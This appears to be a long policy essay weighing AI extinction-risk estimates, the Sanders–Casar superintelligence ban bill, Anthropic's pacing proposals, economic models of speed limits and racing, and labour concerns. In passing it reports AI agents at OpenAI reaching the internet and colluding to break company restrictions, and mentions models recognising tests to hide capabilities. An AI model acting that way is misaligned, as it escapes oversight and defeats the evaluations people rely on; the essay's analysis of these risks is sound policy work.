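The best-known figures come from a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. In it, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances will cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%. AI Impacts, which organised the survey, says in its *FAQ* that four versions of the question produced similar answers. Three had a median of 5% and one had a median of 10%.

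In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, critics complain that speculative scenarios like these distract from harms AI already causes, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Their complaint is about priorities and does not show that 5% is too high. A bigger weakness of the survey is that people who are good at building AI may be no better than anyone else at forecasting its effects on civilisation.

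Other polls add less evidence than they seem to. At a public event at Harvard University, the audience's average estimate before the discussion was 50.5%, but people worried about AI are more likely to attend such an event. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) asked 241 AI models the researchers' question. Their answers are not independent evidence, because the models learned from what people have written.

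People inside AI companies have given higher figures than the typical researcher. The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman collects several in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), and the proposed treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Amodei's.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers in 2023 (median) | 5% | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given |
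| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction within ten years |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction, no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (reported) | 70% | Extinction within three years, if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown |

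These estimates measure different things. Amodei's wording could include a disaster that most people survive. Williams assumes that nobody intervenes, while the researchers' question set no such condition, so their answers could allow for government action. *The AI Risk Spectrum* adds that estimates depend heavily on assumptions about how AI will develop and how hard it will be to align (to get it to pursue the goals its developers intend).

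There is little evidence that could reconcile the numbers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, calls the science of losing control of AI "nascent" and says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. Companies publish alignment test results, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on the tests.

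Evaluators can say somewhat more about existing models. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of mid-July 2026 were low. But its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the danger from AI that automates AI research, also calls it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

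Such reviews depend on what a company is willing to show. METR had extensive non-public data for this one, but *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of that review, though it removed nothing. Low risk from the models of mid-2026 is also little reassurance about superintelligence, which could do far more than those models.

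So a large risk from superintelligence is plausible but unproven. Counted in expected lives, as in Barnett's trade-off between delay and risk, removing just the survey's median risk of 5% would justify a delay of about six years, even if superintelligence would have prevented every death in that time. But this holds only if researchers know how to use those years to remove the risk.

Häggström wants developers to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system, and he argues that current tests cannot show this. No finite set of tests covers every situation a model will meet. A capable model may recognise a test and hide what it can do. The staff who run the tests are also exposed to whatever they are testing. These are good objections, but they are a problem for anyone who says the benefits can simply come later, because if no test can ever show that a superintelligence is safe, a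 ban that lasts until somebody proves safety will be permanent.

### Which benefits need superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence alone would leave existing AI systems in use. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank that opposes a ban, argues that AI's benefits are "already tangible" while many of the worst risks remain speculative (ITIF (2026)), but the tangible benefits come from those existing systems. For example, Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated that today's chatbots are worth $172 billion a year to American users. Businesses could also keep finding new uses for current models for years.

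In *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, the campaign group ControlAI draws this line. It proposes that countries prohibit superintelligence, but it treats computing power and current AI systems differently because they have so many other uses. That line is harder to draw for future systems. An AI that could run a medical research programme by itself would match human experts at a wide range of work, and much of its knowledge of viruses would help someone design a weapon as well as a vaccine. Barnett doubts that specialised tools can produce medical advances on their own, since these often depend on progress in other industries.

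Bostrom's build-or-never model can show how much a safer alternative would matter. It compares superintelligence with no improvement at all, although the relevant comparison is with the best option that doesn't risk everyone's life. In the version with modest medical gains, success raises remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 60, and the risk cutoff is 33%. Suppose narrower AI could safely provide ten of those twenty extra years. Building superintelligence then raises life expectancy only if

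(1 − x) × 60 > 50

and the cutoff falls to about 17%. If narrower AI could provide fifteen of the years, it falls to about 8%. But if superintelligence offers 1,400 years, ten extra years from safer tools barely matter, and the cutoff moves only from 97% to 96%.

The premise that the benefits are separable is therefore strong for ordinary prosperity and improvements to existing medicine, which narrower systems could partly supply and people could enjoy later. It is weakest for a rapid end to ageing, on which Bostrom's case for haste mostly depends. Someone who thinks that only superintelligence can end ageing, and that it would do so quickly, has a reason to take risks, one that extra income does not provide.

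### A bill to ban superintelligence

On 23 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence in the United States. It would also pause work on the most advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had set safety rules.

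The bill's definition of superintelligence is broader than the usual one. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, includes systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. That would include powerful AI as well as systems far beyond all humans. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, says the bill's text covers systems that beat people in most domains, which is somewhat narrower. Both versions also include any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

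The "match or exceed" wording might lead a regulator to conclude that a product already on sale is illegal. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the plan, and the company's president said the model might count as artificial general intelligence, or AI that equals human reasoning, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

The pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, and would end once the department was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. Companies would then need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that they would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" abilities, such as deceiving people, modifying their own functions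 or helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, Sanders and Casar focus mostly on control and consent. They say that AI executives admit they do not fully understand their own systems. They also cite July 2026 news that more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI had got onto the internet, exchanged messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Sanders wants the public, rather than "a handful of Big Tech oligarchs", to decide humanity's future.

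The sponsors also say that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta promised to stop if their technology advanced faster than their safeguards, and have done nothing meaningful to keep that promise. That charge was partly out of date by the time they introduced the bill because, as Cotra notes, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs.

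Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, says it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which wants Congress to confront the risks of superintelligence, called for "a more measured approach".

### Objections to the bill

In *The Sanders-Casar “Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act” is AI Authoritarianism* (2026), Adam Thierer and Nicholas Thielman of the R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes government control of AI, warn that the bill would give the government comprehensive control over AI and advanced computing. They also say it would damage economic growth, national security and free speech. Casar answers that no other industry chooses how much risk to impose on the public. This is a fair defence of safety approvals,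 but the worry about concentrated power remains, because a single department would decide who may build the most capable systems.

R Street also calls the pause indeterminate. This objection is hard to answer because the bill ties the end of the pause to staffing and rules, and a president who wanted to prolong it could leave posts empty. A fixed deadline would prevent that, but the pause could then end before any rules existed.

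Thierer and Thielman cite a projection of $10.3 trillion in AI investment between 2025 and 2032. The figure reflects how much companies expect to spend, and no doubt how much they hope to earn, but not the danger to everybody else. Some of that investment would also be useful for running AI that the bill permits. Thierer and Thielman say the bill contradicts Sanders's earlier proposals for public ownership of AI companies and a fund to share their profits, because a smaller industry would produce less to share. They are right about the revenue, but someone can consistently want to forbid the most dangerous systems and give the public a larger share of what the remaining ones earn.

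The hardest objection, made by ITIF, is that China would carry on without the United States, so a ban would give up America's lead and leave the danger in place. Häggström answers that Chinese leaders are unlikely to be any more eager to destroy the world than American ones. ControlAI supports a ban even if only one country adopts it, because an uncontrollable system also threatens the country that builds it. These replies are strongest if Chinese leaders also fear losing control. If they think they can manage superintelligence, an American ban would delay the catastrophe but not prevent it.

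The bill would direct the US government to seek international agreements. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction would require all the relevant companies and governments to coordinate. President Trump said that week that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", according to Roll Call. If he is right, the United States could pause while it negotiated without falling behind, but China would eventually catch up under a permanent ban that it had not joined.

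## The case for building it at a controlled pace

Supporters of *pacing* want to deliberately limit how fast the most capable AI systems advance. This is a middle course between a permanent ban, which would give up most of what powerful AI could offer, and an all-out race, which makes no sacrifice for safety. Supporters accept that some of the gain would come later.

In August 2025, the entrepreneur John Collison interviewed Amodei for the podcast episode *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* and suggested that if AI could bring growth of 10% a year, the biggest risk might be slowing it down too much. Amodei replied that he understood the harm of delay because members of his family had died of diseases that became curable a few years later. But he thought the real trade-off was more like accepting 9% growth instead of 10% to "buy insurance against all of these risks".

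An economy growing at 10% a year doubles in 7.3 years, and one growing at 9% doubles in 8. After a decade the slower economy is about 9% smaller and needs about one more year to reach the size the faster one already has. By the simple count of expected lives set out earlier, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points.

Calling the lost growth "insurance" is slightly misleading. Insurance pays out after a loss, and nobody could collect after human extinction, so giving up growth has to make extinction less likely instead. Amodei didn't say how much less likely, and the case for pacing depends heavily on that number.

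A commenter noticed a tension between the interview and Anthropic's earlier writing. In 2023 the company said that, without sufficient evidence otherwise, it should assume that making AI safe might be extremely hard, in which case AI progress might have to stop. Giving up one point of growth would hardly be enough then. Amodei has since said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

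### From an open letter to a draft law

Amodei's proposals became stricter during 2026. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, he compared frontier models to aeroplanes and proposed that outside evaluators test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. He added that the most powerful systems might one day be more like nuclear materials, and would then need tougher rules.

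Those rules would have governed which models companies release, but not how fast they develop them. Anthropic went further the same month and suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI, loosely modelled on treaties about intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American that he did not think the suggestion was a genuine call to slow down.

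In July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other AI companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It says that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted by the blogger Manton Reece, 2026). By late September it had more than 1,300 signatures, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing AI development, which is a more modest request than asking for an immediate slowdown.

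Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* collects reactions to the idea. Daniel Eth compares a pause to stepping on a car's brakes, and pacing to not fitting the car with a rocket engine that would take it from 65 miles an hour to 10,000, or at least not one that nobody can turn off. Another commenter liked the idea of a speed limit but didn't know how anyone would measure the speed.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), the essay behind his September call for a slowdown, Amodei predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He still argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. "Progress will still seem fast," he writes. He wants outside evaluators placed inside companies, and he wants democratic governments and industry to control the pace together. He also wants the United States to seek a safety agreement with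 China while keeping its export controls on chips.

The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. According to *Anthropic CEO提出AI立法五项原则，称已推迟下一代模型训练至少六周* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 每经网, if a new model could substantially improve the next generation, its developer would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it for that purpose. The wait should prevent a chain of models from building ever stronger successors with no human involved. The government could also stop a company from training or releasing a model that did not meet safety requirements.

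Anthropic has started with smaller steps. It will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to make future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident prompted the delay. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, but he hopes a wider slowdown could provide a year or two for safety research.

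Amodei objects to treating AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. The chance depends on how developers train, test and restrain their systems, so he thinks people should ask how to build AI as well as whether to build it. He is right that the risk isn't fixed, but whether people should build AI still depends on how far careful developers could reduce the risk and how much of the remaining risk comes from careless ones.

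### Anthropic's interest in going slower

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). He meant that a company was seeking rules that would serve its own business. Lotz notes that the essay appeared less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. Fudenberg and Koh cite other critics who fear that government intervention would mainly protect established companies and their profits.

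The charge is plausible. An established company can spread the cost of audits and security over billions of dollars in sales, which a new one cannot do. If every company has to slow down, the leader is also more likely to stay ahead. Anthropic would benefit from both effects. But the testing rules would apply only above a threshold of computing power, which would spare most start-ups. A six-week delay that no rival has to match is also a real disadvantage.

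A company can also want a slowdown for selfish reasons and be right that one is needed, since a catastrophe would destroy its business too. The terms of the law are therefore a better guide to its merits than Amodei's motives. The important terms are who chooses the evaluators, whether newcomers can pass the tests at a reasonable cost, and whether the waits apply as strictly to Anthropic as to everyone else. In his June proposal, Amodei asks for safeguards against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The law also needs safeguards against favouring the companies that helped to write the rules.

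### When it pays to wait and learn

Economists had studied the choice between speed and caution before the letter. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman analyse a technology that raises productivity but might cause great harm, with society learning about the harm over time. They find that people should adopt it gradually. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose.

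An invented example shows why. Suppose a technology would be worth $5 billion a year for twenty years if it is safe, but has a 10% chance of being dangerous and causing a loss of $400 billion. Using it everywhere immediately has an expected value of (0.9 × $100 billion) − (0.1 × $400 billion), or $50 billion. If waiting a year would reveal whether it is dangerous, people would lose the first year's benefit but could abandon a dangerous technology before it did any harm. Waiting would then have an expected value of 0.9 × $95 billion, or $85.5 billion, which is $35.5 billion more than immediate use.

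The answer changes if people can undo the harm, or if they can learn about it only by using the technology. The table also includes a one-year trial at a tenth of full scale.

| Expected value, $ billion | Full use now | Wait a year | One-year trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time reveals the danger, harm is permanent | 50 | 85.5 | 82 |
| Time reveals the danger, people can limit the loss to $20 billion | 88 | 85.5 | 85.8 |
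| Only use reveals the danger, harm is permanent | 50 | 45.5 | 82 |
| Only use reveals the danger, and a trial can cause all the harm | 50 | 45.5 | 46 |

In the second row, immediate use is best because a mistake does little harm. The third row is closer to Joshua Gans (2025), who examined what happens when people learn about harms through adoption. He found that this generally favours faster adoption, since a society learns nothing by waiting. In the example, a small trial does best because it reveals the danger with a tenth of the possible harm.

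Limiting the release of powerful AI may not limit the harm it can do. A chatbot that gives bad medical advice does harm roughly in proportion to its number of users, so a limited release is a sensible test. A system that could escape human control, however, might do all its damage from a single laboratory. Developers can still learn from weaker models, but only if those models fail in the same ways as stronger ones.

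In practice people learn in both ways, and a regulator usually knows less than the company. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for a rule that works well even in the worst case, whatever the company knows and however little it cares about harm to others. They propose an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up a technology in each period and changes as new evidence comes in.

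The regulator sets the cap at the pace she would choose herself, using only what she knows. If the company knows nothing more, no other rule can do better. If it does know more, it may choose to go slower than the cap. In the model, the company cares less about harm, relative to gains, than the public does, so any information that leads the company to slow down would make the public want to slow down too. The company's private information can therefore only improve on the regulator's plan. A tax on scaling up works less well because it can make a company stop early when continuing would have been safe.

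Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that an adaptive speed limit is the only rule of this kind that the regulator would never want to rewrite later. This matters because a company may not believe in a limit it expects the government to abandon. But Koh and Sanguanmoo model only one company and assume that the regulator can see how far the technology has advanced.

### A risk ceiling and a deadline

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, proposed four ways to pace American companies in August 2026:

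- a temporary pause on improving the most capable models, with all computing power going to customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70% and 25%
- a delay, of nine months for example, before companies may use a new model for AI research
- a ceiling on existential risk, such as 1% a month for each company, with outside assessors to estimate it

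Amodei's 60 to 90 days is a shorter version of the third option. The fourth is the most direct, but a rival might overtake a company that takes too long to meet the ceiling. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, studies this conflict in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026).

His model covers the period between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually everything. A company divides its computing power between customers, research that makes AI more capable, and safety research. The monthly hazard, or rate at which a catastrophe occurs if it has not happened yet, is

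λ = (h + k × speed) × e^(−S)

Here h is the danger of having an AI model of a given capability in use, and it lasts as long as the model does. The second danger, k, comes from each step up to a stronger model. S is the stock of safety knowledge, and each increase of 0.69 in S halves both dangers for the current model and all later ones. As in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the total hazard, H, determines the probability of catastrophe, which here is 1 − e^(−H).

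In this formula, going slower leaves more time for safety knowledge to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, but people also spend longer living with each earlier model. If safety research achieves nothing, only the longer exposure remains. Gan calculates that minimum shares for customers and safety would then raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a long delay in using new models for research would raise it by 16.8 points. Bostrom's estimates of the best delay depend on a similar unknown.

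Gan takes his main inputs from the AI Futures Project. He assumes that at full speed the period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe, and that a foreign rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. He caps the total hazard at about 4.9% a month, or 1.6% for each of three companies, and allows no stage of development to arrive more than 12 months late.

Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in use would be about 57 times as dangerous as this ceiling allows, so researchers would need to halve the danger almost six times. With all computing power devoted to safety, each halving takes 2.9 months, and the whole reduction takes about 17. The company has 30 months, the original 18 plus the 12 of permitted delay. If safety research were less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, 30 months would not be enough, and no rule could guarantee that the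 company meets both the ceiling and the deadline.

Gan proposes learning first, then developing AI on the original schedule, delayed by up to a year. In the strictest version, the company spends the first 12 months entirely on safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that time, so it can repeat the original research programme with 12.5% of its computing power instead of 50% and put the rest into safety. This version keeps to the ceiling even if safety research is only 69% as productive as Gan assumes. A version with 7.5 months of learning works if his assumed productivity is right.

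| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Services lost over five years | Services lost over two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | As assumed | 75% | None | None |
| Strictest plan | 69% of assumed | 8% | 13% | All |
| Strictest plan | As assumed | 2% | 13% | All |
| Cheapest plan | As assumed | 8% | 4.1% | About half |

The strictest plan cuts the risk from 75% to 8% and gives up only 13% of five years' services, but it would be hard to carry out because customers get nothing for 30 months (last column). A company would have to survive that long without sales, and hospitals and businesses that already rely on AI would have to do without it. The five-year loss is small only because computing power and quality grow so fast that the first two years contain about 7% of the five-year total.

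Gan's percentages also describe AI services rather than national income, so they are not directly comparable with Amodei's percentage point of growth. They leave out the chance that a catastrophe will end those services altogether, which is three in four at full speed. Including that risk would make the slower plans look much better.

The model's inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measured values. The most important one is how well safety research works. The group guessed that strict outside assessment of risks would lower the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. Gan treats that assessment as a year's pause and infers that a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger. The model therefore assumes that extra time makes AI safer and cannot be evidence for it. It does show what follows if the assumption is roughly right, and how quickly the promised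 benefit disappears if the assumption is too optimistic.

The 75% risk is also far above the median estimate of 5% among AI researchers. Gan repeats the calculation for full-speed risks of 25%, 10% and 5%, lowering the ceiling in proportion, and the required productivity of safety research stays the same. Giving up the services then brings a much smaller reward, because there is less danger to remove.

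Companies could do some of this without delaying development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan considers moving computing power from customers to safety research early on while keeping the development schedule unchanged. Customers lose 11.5% of their services during the 18 months, and the risk falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if it starts lower. This reduction is useful, but most of the improvement in his stricter plans requires extra time.

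### If rivals do not slow down

A company that slows down alone may let a less careful one take the lead. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies competing for a commercial prize, where any one of them can cause a catastrophe that ruins all three. Each company improves its chance of winning by going faster, but bears only part of the danger this creates. When they race, they finish in 18 months with a 75% risk of catastrophe. Under a common speed rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the risk is 4.1%.

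If one company adopts the slower pace alone, the others slow down only partly, and much of the benefit disappears. By the same reasoning, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence would not slow the race, because it commits its signatories to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it in September 2026. Gan calculates that if all three companies in his model had to devote a quarter of their computing power to safety but could still race, the risk would fall only to about 54%.

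These results need some caution because Gan set the strength of competition to make the companies race as fast as the AI Futures Project expects. When he starts from a risk below about 12%, no strength of competition produces that speed. The common rule in his model is also best for the companies, without counting the interests of customers and the rest of the public. This supports part of Sacks's suspicion, since companies would benefit from a joint slowdown. It also explains why they might ask a government to impose a slowdown that none of them would begin alone.

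*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that more competitors make the problem worse. When the same resources are split among more companies, a larger share goes into speed and a smaller share into safety. If the market is large enough, companies race even though the expected value of reaching their goal is negative for them. Mergers, binding commitments or a cautious public developer could help in some circumstances, though mergers would also concentrate power over AI.

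Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful about voluntary restraint. In their model, two companies watch each other and can change speed at any moment, while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible only when the leading company's AI gets ahead of safety research. If the danger is low, both companies race. If it is high, both keep to the pace of safety research, because racing would probably destroy their profits. At levels of danger in between, they may race or hold back, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

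Suppose racing makes both companies' profits grow ten percentage points a year faster than keeping pace with safety would. In this model, restraint can be more profitable for them only if racing carries a yearly risk of ruin above roughly 10%. Amodei's 10–25% chance of catastrophe, spread evenly over a decade, is about 1–3% a year. Companies in a fast-growing market would probably race at that level of risk because it is too small to outweigh their commercial gains, even though the public, which has far more to lose than the companies' profits, would want them to stop.

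Restraint is also harder to maintain if companies can hide their best models. Fudenberg and Koh find that the longer a company can keep an advance secret, the bigger the lead it can build before its rival responds, and the more tempting it is to cheat. This is a good argument for Amodei's evaluators inside companies. Rivals could learn from the evaluators' reports that nobody is secretly racing, and the public could learn whether a model is safe.

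A law could bind every American company but not China. The AI Futures Project estimates the leading country's advantage at only four to eight months. The common rule in Gan's racing model would delay completion by 51 months, so the United States could not follow it alone and stay ahead. Even Amodei's waits could use up much of the year that a rival would need to catch up. Waiting 60 to 90 days for each of four successive models would add eight to twelve months if all progress stopped during the waits, though companies could keep working with older models and lose less time.

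Fear of losing the race can also make governments accept dangers they would otherwise reject. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might tolerate a greater than 10% risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed worse. Amodei proposes lengthening the American lead with export controls on chips while negotiating with China. The controls make negotiation harder, because China has less reason to trust a partner that is trying to hold it back. Without a longer lead or an agreement that each side can verify, American companies can slow down by only months without losing their lead, while the safety work may take years.

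## The case for putting workers and institutions first

Slowing down powerful AI would not change who owns it or whose work it replaces. People who put workers and institutions first think those questions matter more than the total economic gain, because a country's output can double while most of its people lose income and influence. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) describes how this could happen. If machines did most of the work, wages would no longer reliably distribute what an economy produces. Output could then keep growing while people became less healthy and had less control over their lives.

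### Work as more than a wage

Pope Leo XIV discussed labour and AI in his 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. He had raised the subject in May 2025, two days after his election, when he told the cardinals that AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. He said he had chosen his name mainly because of Leo XIII, whose encyclical *Rerum Novarum* (1891) dealt with workers in the industrial revolution.

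The Catholic teaching that began with *Rerum Novarum* values work for what it does for the worker as well as for what it produces. In *Laborem Exercens* (1981), John Paul II wrote that work exists for the person, rather than the other way around. He thought machines normally helped workers but could harm them by taking away their jobs or by removing the satisfaction and responsibility from the jobs that were left. On this view, a government payment equal to the lost wage does not make up for the whole loss.

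Ruan reaches a similar conclusion without relying on theology. Work gives people a routine, an identity, social contact and bargaining power, and each would need its own replacement. But plenty of jobs are dull or dangerous, and many people would happily leave theirs if the income continued. The argument is therefore a better reason for giving workers a say in how employers use AI than for preserving every job.

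Unions mostly ask for a say in how AI is developed and used. The AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets out the priorities of the largest federation of American unions. Employers would have to negotiate with their workers before adopting new technology. If AI did cost jobs, workers would get advance notice, income support and proper retraining. A human would review automated decisions about matters such as pay and dismissal, and workers could appeal them. The federation also wants AI companies to get creators' consent and pay them before training models on their work, and it wants unions involved in publicly funded AI research. None of these demands would stop a company from developing more powerful AI.

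Unions have already won some protections from AI. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, chief negotiator of the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, said that every agreement it has negotiated contains AI protections, including consent and fair pay for digital replicas, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* mentions limits on surveillance and protections against displacement, and urges Congress to pass the PRO Act, a bill that would make it easier to form a union. But some union leaders who embrace AI face opposition from the rank and file, Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*.

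Bargaining in one workplace may not be enough. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models an economy in which a firm that replaces its workers also reduces other firms' sales, because the people it lays off have less to spend. With ten equal firms, each bears only a tenth of the sales lost through its own layoffs, so they all automate more than is best even for their combined profits. A union can reduce this excess at its own firm but cannot remove it, because most of the harm falls on other firms. An agreement among all the firms would solve the problem, but the model implies that they would not reach one. The effect would be smaller if the owners of AI spent most of what they gained.

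### If states no longer need their citizens' work

A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a similar argument about whole countries in *Gradual Disempowerment*. People steer governments and markets deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy, but governments and markets also serve people because they cannot run without human labour. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need helped persuade rulers to build schools and extend political rights.

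If AI systems produced most of the taxable income and did most of the work of the civil service and the police, a government would lose little by ignoring its citizens. Elections might continue, but politicians would rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and for drafting them. The police could use AI to predict protests and break them up before they had any effect.

Humans could lose control without any AI system rebelling. A firm that insisted on human managers would lose business to one that did not, and governments would face the same pressure from rival states. In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people stay rich and GDP grows quickly, but humans direct less and less of the economy. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until many people struggle to meet basic needs. If the loss of control were permanent, it would be an existential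 catastrophe even if nobody died.

The argument also undermines the usual way of weighing gain against risk. In the power plant example, better engineering could have reduced the risk of an accident without reducing output. Here, replacing human labour causes both the economic gain and the loss of control. A forecast of faster growth could therefore be a forecast of greater danger, at least if the growth came from replacing people.

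Kulveit and colleagues compare an AI-powered state to a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and so depends less on its citizens. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on AI use, takes the comparison too far by claiming that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Saudi Arabia and Oman are high-income countries whose governments spend heavily on their citizens, but those citizens cannot vote their rulers out. The comparison is therefore better evidence that people would lose political influence than that they would become poor. Norway, which was a democracy long before it found oil, shows that good institutions can survive oil wealth, although Norwegians still work and pay taxes.

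*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, answers that people will still be able to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners are some evidence for this. They do little paid work, yet democratic governments treat them generously because they vote. But their countries still depend on other people's labour, and no democracy has yet had to survive without that dependence.

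Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Their model has feedback that makes the problem worse but none that slows it down, which he thinks is implausible given how often people have resisted or redirected new technologies. Even the expectation of powerful AI may set off major conflicts before it arrives. The Sanders bill and the union contracts lend his objection some support.

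Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance to become harder over time, as companies use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion. Much therefore depends on whether people act while employers and governments still need them. Kulveit and colleagues don't estimate how likely people are to fail to do so, and they admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing the outcome. They also say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough, so a safety test on a single model could not rule out this danger.

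### Steering AI towards assistance

The economist Daron Acemoglu has long argued that people can choose what kind of technology to develop. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, apply the argument to AI. They call a technology pro-worker if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do, and they distinguish five kinds of technological change:

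- Labour-augmenting technology makes workers better at the tasks they already do.
- Capital-augmenting technology makes machines better or cheaper at the tasks they already do.
- Automating technology gives workers' tasks to machines.
- Expertise-levelling technology lets less expert workers do what used to require an expert.
- Task-creating technology gives people new kinds of work.

They think only the last is unambiguously good for workers. Electricians, for example, needed new expertise when buildings acquired computer networks and automatic lighting.

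Two imaginary tools for aircraft mechanics show what steering could mean. The United States had 161,000 of these mechanics in 2024, with median pay of $79,000. The first tool uses a camera on the worker's hard hat to give instructions so detailed that "any kid with a screwdriver" can maintain an aircraft. The second advises a trained mechanic on which tests to run, fills in the paperwork and creates practice cases. An airline might get reliable repairs from either tool, but the first would make the mechanic's training worthless, while the second would make it more useful.

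Acemoglu and colleagues think the market favours AI that automates expertise over AI that makes it more valuable. Leading firms expect to earn more from automation, and many AI researchers regard machines that exceed all human abilities as their highest goal. The remedies they consider include public investment in AI for health care and education, stronger competition policy, a greater voice for workers, and changes to a tax code that favours equipment over labour.

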